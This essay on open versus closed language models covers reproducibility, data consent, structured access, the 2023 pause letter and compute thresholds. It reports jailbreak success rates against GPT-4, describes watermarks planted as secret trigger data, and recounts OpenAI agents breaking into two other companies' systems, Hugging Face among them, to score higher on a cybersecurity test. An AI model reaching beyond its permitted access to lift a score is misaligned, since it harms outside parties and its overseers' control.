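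Chen and colleagues published a revision in October with 500 composites added to the 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, a drop of 33 points instead of 95. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, had found the two versions equally bad. The results probably differed because the new composites included numbers with small factors. More than half of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the original test, are even. If both versions answered the primes as they had in July, the new totals imply that the March version recognised about 70% of the composites and the June version 99.8%. This is consistent with the March version spotting easy divisors and otherwise answering "prime", and the June version calling practically every number composite. The March version was better at this mixture of numbers with this prompt, but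 the June version might have done as well with another prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the first paper only because OpenAI still offered both snapshots, and they could only ask those snapshots more questions. With the weights, a researcher could have read the probability that each version gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word. If the June version gave "yes" a probability of 4% for primes and 1% for composites, it would always answer no but could still tell the two apart, and counting anything above 2% as a yes would restore its accuracy. If it gave both 2%, no cutoff would separate them, at least for that prompt. The researcher could also have typed the opening of a step-by-step solution into the model's reply and let it continue, to see whether it could still reason through the problem when it could not skip the steps.

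Access to the weights would not have shown where the habit came from. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that one version had been fine-tuned on more questions about primes and another on more questions about composites, but only the fine-tuning data could confirm that.

Nobody can now settle the matter through OpenAI's ordinary API, because OpenAI shut down the March version on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June version's shutdown for 23 October. By November the June version no longer appeared on OpenAI's list of models awaiting retirement. Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' answers, so outsiders can still reread those but cannot ask the models anything new.

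The same paper contains a good argument for hosted models. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 questions that a model ought to refuse. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June. When they added a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could give every user the safer version at once. Someone who had downloaded the March weights would have had an unchanging model to study, but it would have kept its original faults.

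### Consent, privacy, access and dependence

Rogers's main objections are about method, and they would hold even if OpenAI had obtained permission for all of its training data. The ethical objections concern where the data came from, what happens to people's information, who gets to use the models and who controls them. Advocates of openness often made these points together, but publishing the weights helps with only some of them.

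Codex illustrates the dispute over training data. It had learned mainly from code in public GitHub repositories. In November 2022 the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick sued Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot, a paid product built on Codex, reproduced people's code without the attribution their licences required. A programmer with the weights could test at length whether the model repeats her code, but to find out whether it was trained on her code, she would need the training set or a reliable index of it. Publishing the dataset would let her check, but it would not mean she had agreed to the use of her work, and an open dataset can consist entirely of material that its owners never consented to share.

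In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) examined how much of this the open models of 2023 disclosed. They looked for chatbots whose developers presented them as open alternatives to ChatGPT, found at least 15 from the previous six months, and graded each as open, partly open or closed on 13 features. Five features covered whether the developers had released the code, the data and weights of the underlying language model, and the data and weights from the later training on human feedback, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Six covered documentation, from the licence to a scientific paper. The last two covered whether the chatbot came as a software package and whether it had an API.

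All 15 systems were much more open than ChatGPT, but several were less open than they first seemed. Many small projects published their own code but built on someone else's language model, which had been trained on web-scraped data they could not document. At most half shared their human-feedback data, even though it records the work of paid annotators and is where an outsider would look for signs of exploitation. None of the systems had a peer-reviewed paper. The most open were BigScience's instruction-following version of BLOOM and Open Assistant, a chatbot trained on data from volunteers.

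The Falcon models show how quickly the origins of data become obscure. Their developer advertised them for research and commercial use, but Liesenfeld and colleagues found that the models incorporated data from Baize, a project that prohibited commercial use. Baize had generated its conversations by having ChatGPT talk to itself. A user could therefore have Falcon's weights and a permissive licence and still be relying on material that the developer had no right to offer.

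Liesenfeld and colleagues called AI safety a "pretext" for secrecy, on the grounds that OpenAI was already selling models that did harm. The argument is weak, since a company can sell a harmful model and still be right that publishing its weights would increase the harm. But their case for disclosure does not depend on OpenAI's motives. Researchers have traced ethical problems in published datasets, and the owners of some datasets have withdrawn them as a result. Outsiders cannot check a secret dataset for such problems. Liesenfeld and colleagues say that open data does not resolve the copyright questions raised by scraping the internet.

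Open models similarly protect some people's privacy but may harm that of others. Users of a hosted chatbot send their questions to a company, which may keep them. Open weights solve this for anyone who can run the model on their own computers, so a hospital or a lawyer can use it without the text leaving the building. People whose personal details are in the training data get no such benefit. They need to know what the data contains, and publishing the weights may leave them worse off. If a hosted model repeats someone's address, its owner can filter the output for every user, which is impossible once strangers have their own copies. Publishing the training data would help answer the question of consent, but it would expose these people even more directly. A searchable index of the data, or inspection by an approved auditor, would be a sensible compromise.

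One argument for open models is that training costs make access to AI unequal. Liesenfeld and colleagues describe a "compute divide" between universities and the few companies that can afford to train large models. In *LLMs, Innovation, and Capitalism*, an essay written mostly in February 2023, Li argued that closed models were a democratic problem because they limited which kinds of AI people could build. Open weights help a great deal, because a university that could never have trained LLaMA can adapt it to a language or a medical speciality that no company finds profitable. But Li also noted that the open copies of GPT-3 were several versions behind the best models, so open weights gave outsiders good access only to older technology.

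The Codex affair illustrated the complaint that closed models leave users dependent on the company that runs them. Willison, the programmer who had followed LLaMA's spread to phones, doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but complained about OpenAI's lack of release notes. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (Willison, 2023), he asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "undocumented and mysterious ways every few months". People who have a model's weights can decide for themselves when to change versions. They still depend on a large company for the next model, though, because hardly anyone else can afford to train one, and Meta could stop publishing its models at any time. This is partly why LAION, a German non-profit, petitioned that spring for a publicly funded computing centre to train open models.

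### Dated versions, structured access and running costs

Defenders of hosted access can answer several of these complaints without publishing weights. The simplest remedy is for a company to keep old versions available under fixed names. In March 2023 OpenAI promised to maintain its snapshots for three months, and AI Snake Oil called the prospects for reproducible research on them "dim-to-nonexistent". But the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 remained available for three years, and OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, barring safety or legal concerns. Specialised variants get three months' notice, and previews may get two weeks.

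Three years is long enough for most researchers to finish a paper and for a rival to check it, but it is short for a scientific record, and the company still sets the terms. OpenAI has listed versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for shutdown on 14 January 2027, with three months' notice, dated 14 October 2026. Rogers acknowledged that companies have legitimate reasons to retire models, since every old version costs money to maintain and gives attackers another target. A promise of indefinite access would therefore be expensive to keep.

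Structured access is more ambitious. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to identify the minimum access that safety researchers need. They reviewed published papers, interviewed researchers, and sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's answers, preferably with their probabilities; fine-tuning the model; inspecting its internals; altering those internals to see what changes; and obtaining background information, such as the training data, or a family of related models that differ only in size.

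The access researchers needed depended on their subject. Most tests of what a model can do required only sampling its outputs, ideally after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often required researchers to inspect and alter those workings. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" for trusted researchers working on relevant projects, with stable versions, output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of models and better documentation. Such an API would have been enough to test whether the June version of GPT-4 could still distinguish prime numbers from composite ones.

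Bucknall and Trager also heard from researchers who had abandoned projects on behaviour found only in the most capable systems, because they could not get enough access. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, since companies' ordinary APIs were holding back safety research and a weaker open model is sometimes no substitute. If a company will never publish the weights of its best model, outsiders can study it properly only through structured access.

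The technology exists to let outside researchers study a model's internals without giving them the model file. Michaelov and colleagues describe the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American public facility that runs widely used open-weight models on its own computers and lets researchers look inside them for free. Europe has a similar facility. A company could offer the same kind of access to a closed model, though Bucknall and Trager warned that this would need strong security because a model's internals are sensitive. Writing in March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that offered it for a closed model.

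Commercial access has recently narrowed in one respect. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Researchers who need fine-tuning will have to find a model elsewhere or negotiate with OpenAI. The form that Codex users had to fill in raised the same difficulty, because under structured access the company decides who counts as a researcher, even when the applicants are those most likely to embarrass it.

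The last reply is that few people can afford to run a model of BLOOM's size, so a free download may be worth less to a poor university than a cheap account with OpenAI. Styler, a linguist at UC San Diego who favours open models, finds that some small models work surprisingly well on consumer hardware, though they are much worse at recalling facts. Researchers can rent access to large open-weight models from companies that host them. This is also hosted access, which advocates of openness complain about, but several companies can host the same model, so a researcher who loses one supplier can go to another or run the model herself.

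### Which conclusions need which kind of access

Rogers had proposed one rule for all closed models, and Bucknall and Trager had asked researchers what access they wanted. Michaelov and colleagues more systematically examined what conclusions each kind of access allows. They identify three obstacles, the first of which is versioning. As the prime number example showed, a model can change while keeping the same name.

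They call the second the credit assignment problem. A chat window gives people access to a whole system, which may contain hidden instructions, a filter, web search, a memory of earlier conversations or more than one language model. A language model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic, and an outsider who sees only the answer may credit the model with the calculator's work. Even without such extras, a language model produces only a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure has to choose one. That procedure can change the text considerably, and owners of closed systems seldom disclose it.

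The third obstacle is that a model's text output alone contains too little information. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be an unusual choice but would work, and water would not. To test whether a model can distinguish the two, a researcher needs to compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water", because its most probable answer may be neither. The need is more serious for a doctor who uses a model for diagnosis and wants to know how confident it is. She can ask it, but a model has no direct access to its own probabilities, and the number it gives may have little to do with them.

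The table gives Michaelov and colleagues' verdicts, with an example for each kind of conclusion.

| What the researcher wants to establish | Example | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| That some system can do a thing | A chatbot has given a user dangerous advice | Enough | Enough |
| A solution that people can check for themselves | A mathematical proof | Enough | Enough |
| How well a model performs | Its accuracy on primes and composites | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
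| How two models compare | Whether one model design beats another | Only if the version stays fixed and the model can be separated from the system around it | Enough |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its outputs | Whether more training data improves grammar | Only with both of those and fuller information about the outputs | Enough |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its internals | Which parts of the network recognise a prime | Not enough | Sometimes enough; may also need the data or training code |

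The first two rows cover much useful work. A correct proof produced by a closed model still holds after the company retires the model. Studies of how chatbots affect people should usually use closed products too, since hundreds of millions of people talk to them. A closed model's score can also serve as Rogers's upper bound, as evidence that a certain level of performance is possible.

Michaelov and colleagues are stricter about the rows below. They reply to the argument from cost that an experiment's low cost doesn't justify it if its conclusions are unreliable, and they say that researchers should generally not choose a closed model solely for its reported performance. This is right for claims about why one model beats another, but too strict for someone who only wants to know which product works better this month. Their own framework allows that comparison if the version stays fixed long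 enough to finish it.

Their table also somewhat overstates the benefits of open weights. A downloaded model stays the same, and a researcher can study it apart from any surrounding product, but she still may not know whether its training data included the test questions. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that such overlap can drastically affect a score. Rogers's complaint about contaminated tests therefore applies to a model like LLaMA almost as much as to GPT-4. A researcher with the weights can look for signs of memorised questions, but she needs to search the training data to rule memorisation out.

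Studying how a model learns requires even more access. A researcher needs checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, to find out when the model acquired an ability. She needs the training data to trace the ability to particular texts, and several runs that began from different random numbers to tell whether it was a matter of luck. Few developers publish all this. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as models that come with their data, training code and checkpoints.

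## What the pause letter asked for and which models it covered

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked companies to pause building stronger models, whether or not they meant to publish them. Its open letter was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported a week later that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two senior AI researchers, advised on the text and signed it. A few of the early names were false, because the letter spread on social media before the institute was ready and someone maliciously added people to the list. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

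The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to "institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, that made any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories quoted OpenAI's remark that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

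In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute said the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train something beyond GPT-4. Other AI research and development could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. The institute admitted that the governance it wanted would take longer than six months to build, but hoped that a pause would create the political will for it.

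### What "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean

The letter did not define "more powerful". The FAQ first referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which suggests measuring size by the number of parameters. It then said that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold of computation.

These measures can disagree. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had beaten the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less compute, so a regulator going by either size or compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-3 higher. Measuring ability directly would avoid this mistake, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained, which is too late for a rule about training. Developers do know beforehand roughly how much compute they will use, so compute was the most practical measure, even though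 it was not quite what worried the signatories.

Only OpenAI could say exactly where the threshold lay, because it had kept GPT-4's training compute secret. A verifiable pause would have required OpenAI to disclose the figure, at least to an auditor.

### Stopping training and limiting release

The letter asked for a pause in training, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 and Meta could have published LLaMA's weights during the pause. A company that had already finished training a stronger model in secret could arguably have released it too. The letter's FAQ exempted systems "already placed in the market" but did not address finished, unreleased models.

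In the same week, by contrast, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, to stop new releases of GPT, according to the FAQ. A rule like that would let a laboratory train any model but not offer it to the public. Marc Rotenberg, the center's president, had also signed the letter.

The difference between halting training and limiting release is especially important for open models. If a regulator finds a fault in a hosted model, it can order the owner to suspend the service, so a limit on release can still be enforced to some extent after launch. For a model with open weights, the limit has to be applied before publication. A halt to training takes effect even earlier and also prevents leaks, because there is no file to steal until someone has trained the model. But it is much less selective, since it stops models that developers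 would have kept under close guard as well as those they would have given away.

### How far below the threshold the open models were

In April the institute followed the letter with a brief for legislators. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) includes an estimate of GPT-4's training compute by Ben Cottier of Epoch, a research group that tracks how much computation AI models use. Cottier estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 7,000% more compute than GPT-3, which makes 71 times as much. It had also taken about eight times as much as Google's Minerva, the next model down. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so the estimate for GPT-4 is

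71 × 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, training it took

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

LLaMA used about one thirty-sixth as much training compute as GPT-4, if the estimate for GPT-4 is rounded to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be 36 times too high for LLaMA to reach the threshold. The pause would not have covered any language model that the public could download that spring, because none had used more compute than LLaMA.

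The pause would also have let people keep adapting existing models such as LLaMA, since fine-tuning like Stanford's added almost nothing to a model's total compute. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, could sign the letter without giving up anything his company had released, because Stable Diffusion was a much smaller project than LLaMA.

Meta could hardly have reached the threshold in time with the 2,048 GPUs it had used for the largest LLaMA. Running continuously for six months at the same speed, they would have performed about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of GPT-4's total. Matching GPT-4 would have taken them just over two years and 37 million GPU-hours, or about $75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta could have bought or reassigned more chips, but a university or a group of hobbyists could not, so the institute was right that few actors could reach the threshold.

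The table shows the results of the same formula for some of the best-known open models, using the parameter and token counts their developers published. For DeepSeek-V3, the parameter count includes only active parameters.

| Model | Weights available | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2% |
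| LLaMA, largest version | March 2023 (leak) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1% |
| Llama 2, largest version | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 19% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 190% |
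| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 16% |

A six-month pause starting on the date of the letter would have ended on 22 September 2023. Developers released both Falcon models and Llama 2 within that time, and none of the three came near the letter's threshold. A pause would probably have helped open developers narrow the gap with OpenAI and Google, because open models could have kept improving while those companies' best models did not.

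### What a longer pause would have done to open models

The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months and wanted the laboratories to have safety protocols in place before they resumed training. The request made no exception for developers who intended to publish their weights, or for academic or non-profit projects. It would not have affected open developers in 2023, but only because their models were still below the threshold. If the pause had lasted until mid-2024 with the same threshold, Meta could not have trained the largest Llama 3.1 model.

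A compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute and scored 88.5% on MMLU, against GPT-4's 86.4%. One benchmark doesn't settle which model is more powerful, and the test conditions were not identical. Still, a regulator enforcing the letter's wording might well have stopped DeepSeek-V3, although the measure suggested in the FAQ would have allowed it. The regulator would have had to lower the threshold periodically, and each reduction would have covered more of the developers who publish their weights.

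Many of the institute's other recommendations would have lasted beyond the pause and affected open models more. In its April brief, the institute asked governments to require independent auditors to certify general-purpose models trained on large amounts of compute before deployment. Developers would have to show that they had taken appropriate measures against the risks. For a hosted model, these could include filters and the power to close accounts. A developer that published a model's weights would have neither, and an auditor would have to consider what the model could do after strangers had fine-tuned it.

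The brief also proposed that developers complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Governments would monitor data centres, and chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. An open project like BLOOM, which was trained on a public supercomputer, would have needed the same clearance as OpenAI if its training run was large enough.

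The liability proposal might have discouraged open release the most. The institute wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The developer would also share liability with the deployer for any deployment it had "explicitly or implicitly authorized". A company that publishes weights under a permissive licence authorises many uses by people it does not know, so its lawyers would probably have advised it to stop publishing them.

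### Watermarks in the weights

The letter mentions leaks only in passing, in a request for watermarking systems that could help "track model leaks". In its brief, published five weeks after LLaMA appeared on 4chan, the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta had still not found out who leaked the model, and asked governments to make watermarks in AI models compulsory. It called watermarks effective protection against theft and illegitimate redistribution, because a developer could take legal action against a leaker it had identified.

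This kind of watermark is in the model, unlike the one in the text that Stanford's Alpaca demo produced. The brief names two methods. One is to train the model on secret trigger data, so that it gives a particular odd answer to a particular odd question. The owner can then test a suspicious chatbot by asking the question, without seeing its weights. The other is to write the mark directly into the parameters. In a common version of this method, the owner takes *n* weights, w₁ to wₙ, and draws a secret list of *n* random numbers for each bit of the mark. For bit *j* it calculates

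sⱼ = xⱼ₁w₁ + xⱼ₂w₂ + … + xⱼₙwₙ

where the x's are the secret numbers. A positive sum stands for 1 and a negative sum for 0. In an unmarked model the signs fall at random, so the owner changes the weights very slightly until they spell out the pattern it wants. Twenty bits are enough to give more than a million copies different marks, and an unmarked model would match any one of those marks by chance only about once in a million times.

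To find a leaker, Meta would have needed to put a different mark in each applicant's copy. The same mark in every copy would have proved only that the leaked model was LLaMA, which nobody disputed. Individual marks are possible but not very robust. Two recipients who compare their files can see which weights differ, and fine-tuning or compressing a model may damage its mark by accident.

If the watermarks had worked perfectly and Meta had known the leaker's name on 4 March, it could have sued that person and refused them the next model. The copies on BitTorrent would still have spread, and the people downloading them would have lost nothing. Compulsory watermarks can be useful as a deterrent, however. Suppose each of 500 recipients has a 1% chance of passing the file on, which makes a leak almost certain. If fear of being identified reduced that chance to 0.1%, the probability of no leak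 would rise to 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. That is a big improvement for a research programme with a few hundred members, but it leaves a 39% chance of a leak that nobody can reverse. Watermarks also would not deter a thief who broke into a recipient's computer, because the mark would identify the recipient.

When a developer publishes a model on purpose, there is no leaker to find, but a watermark could still help the developer show that a commercial product contains the model in breach of the licence, as long as the watermark has survived.

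### After the letter

No laboratory paused. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. The FAQ had suggested that the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop, and the letter did not remove that pressure.

Companies began promising to stop under certain conditions, though each would decide for itself when those conditions had been met. A letter from Bernie Sanders's Senate office to AI companies quotes several of these promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its ability to build models. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI made a similar commitment.

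OpenAI paused training in 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of two other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause. The signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted all the leading laboratories to stop together before any such accident happened.

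In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet. As quoted by Fortune (2026), they said the world lacked the tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) complained that none of the earlier calls to brake AI had made "the slightest difference". That is fair with regard to training in 2023, but a March 2026 draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) still quotes the 2023 letter's request for a six-month pause in its findings.

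### Open weights in the later proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. A signatory explained in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The statement does not mention weights or release. The prohibition would not apply to open models short of superintelligence, but it would forbid a superintelligent model even if its developer never released it.

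Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, described the bill as forthcoming. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no compute threshold and does not mention open weights.

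Some of the proposal's wording would still affect open models. The ban covers both developing and deploying, and publishing weights could easily count as deploying. It also extends to any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The developer of an open model would therefore have to predict what strangers could turn it into by fine-tuning, and violations would carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years. The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It could do this on a company's servers, but not on every disk that held a copy of published weights. An agency that took these duties seriously would therefore have a strong reason to forbid open release of the most capable models.

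Another proposal from that month aimed to slow AI by requiring openness. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to support a law under which a company could offer a model to the public only if it published the weights. Models kept for internal use would be exempt. The law would presumably slow AI down by making frontier models less profitable, since rivals could host each one from the day it came out. The proposal almost reverses the 2023 request, because laboratories could train any model and the rule would apply only on release. It might also encourage them to keep their strongest models for internal use.

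Amodei had written his own essay on slowing down that September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) says he considered the 2023 letter premature because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for a slower pace. It also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

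Anthropic's delay is less than a quarter as long as the pause the signatories wanted, and it applies to only one company. It concerns weights only because Anthropic wants to prevent their theft, which would do more good than a watermark that helps trace a stolen copy. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Neither measure restricts anyone else's open models. In July, Amodei (2026) had called such models "a public good" when they lack dangerous capabilities, and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban them, in *Our position on open-weights models*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* that he did want mandatory safety testing.

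The demand for a "verifiable" pause is still hard to meet. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done without a pause. The outside evaluators now working inside the company might be able to find out.

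## How advocates of open models and other critics answered the pause

The German non-profit LAION, whose image collections had helped to train Stable Diffusion, answered the pause letter on 29 March 2023, a day after it became public. It called for more large-scale AI research, funded by governments and with results open to everyone. In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the European Union, the United States, Britain and other willing countries to build a shared supercomputing centre modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory jointly funded by European governments. The centre would have at least 100,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Researchers would run it, and elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it. It would make models like GPT-4 open source and let researchers examine the training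 data. Small companies could then fine-tune the models while keeping full control of the weights and their data.

This was a very large request. Matching GPT-4's estimated training compute would take about 37 million GPU-hours on the GPUs that Meta used for LLaMA. A centre with 100,000 of them could finish in 370 hours, or just over 15 days, if connecting so many chips caused no loss of efficiency. The pause would have applied to this centre as soon as it tried to train a model more powerful than GPT-4. But no government could have built the centre within six months, so the two proposals would have conflicted only if the pause had lasted for years.

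Schuhmann and colleagues called a slowdown "understandable but untenable". They predicted that companies and states would keep advancing "in the dark", while public researchers would lose the ability to check advanced systems for danger. The worry about public researchers doesn't fit the letter well, because no university or volunteer group was near GPT-4's scale, and they could have kept studying every existing model. The worry about secrecy is more serious, and its strength depends on whether anyone could have checked what the companies were doing.

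The petition also accepted that some AI work should be restricted. LAION wanted the centre to include safety laboratories with "well-defined security levels", like those of biological laboratories, where recognised experts would carry out "high-risk developments" under regulation. The results of the safety research would be public, but Schuhmann and colleagues did not specify whether the models would be. High-security biological laboratories, for comparison, publish papers about dangerous viruses without sending samples to everyone who asks. LAION disagreed with the pause letter's signatories about which work should be restricted and who should be in charge of it. It thought a model like GPT-4 was still safe to publish.

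### Products, present harms and a longer halt

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who helped launch Google Brain, argued against the pause in an online conversation in early April. Bill Gates and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt opposed it too, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023). LeCun wanted governments to regulate products, as they do drugs, cars and aircraft, but not research. He called the proposed delay "a new wave of obscurantism" and said that nobody can design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter, complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people wrongly thought it banned AI research.

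LeCun's distinction between research and product development supports the letter more than he seems to have noticed. Later in the conversation he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, since the company no longer revealed how its models worked. If so, the signatories were mostly asking companies to stop developing products. The remaining disagreement is about timing. LeCun wanted regulators to step in when a product reaches the public, while the signatories wanted to act before training.

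Ng pointed out that governments can make a company shut down its servers, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen that has escaped from a laboratory. Acting later may therefore be good enough for a hosted model, but the argument is harder to apply to a model whose weights are public. Ng made it to a colleague from Meta five weeks after the weights of the company's LLaMA model had leaked and could no longer be recalled.

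LeCun and Ng also thought that human-level AI was probably decades away. Ng considered it implausible that, in the coming decades or perhaps centuries, an AI would escape and outwit the billions of people who wanted to stop it. Nothing that drastic has happened, but OpenAI's agents broke into two other companies' systems in 2026, and it would be rash to count on having decades. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* more recently argued against acting on "speculative projections". It proposes permitting powerful open models by default and weighting each estimate of risk by how confident people are in it. Taken literally, this weighting would make a model look safer the less anyone knew about its dangers.

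Four researchers known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models made a different complaint. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harm AI companies were already doing. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted those affected, such as artists, gig workers and the people who filter models' outputs, to have a say in what gets built.

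Gebru and colleagues' main demand was for regulation that enforced transparency. Developers would have to disclose their training data and model architectures, which BLOOM's developers had already done and OpenAI had just refused to do for GPT-4. Gebru and colleagues did not ask anyone to publish weights. They also wanted the builders of a system to be accountable for its outputs, which might have discouraged developers from publishing weights, because accountability is a heavy burden when strangers can retrain the model.

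The Future of Life Institute replied that it also cared about present harms, citing its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. This fairly answered the charge of indifference, but didn't settle which problems legislators should take up first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought the letter raised the right subjects but misidentified the risks. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they responded to the letter's warning about machine-made propaganda by arguing that propaganda is harder to distribute than to write. Open models good enough to write it had existed for some time, and Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no prominent campaign that used one. They worried more about people trusting a model that makes things up. The news site CNET, for example, had drafted 77 financial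 articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that containment was already failing, because a 4-gigabyte model based on LLaMA, which they put in the same class as GPT-3, could run on a 2020 MacBook Air. They were right that nobody could contain a file like that, but the letter did not try to. A laptop that can run a compressed model of GPT-3's class cannot train a successor to GPT-4.

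Narayanan and Kapoor observed that models were rapidly getting cheaper to build. This is a better argument against a pause, because a fixed compute limit might work for a year or two but, as DeepSeek-V3 showed, not for much longer. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules suited to each use, such as search or medicine. These rules could apply to an app whether it ran on an open or a closed model.

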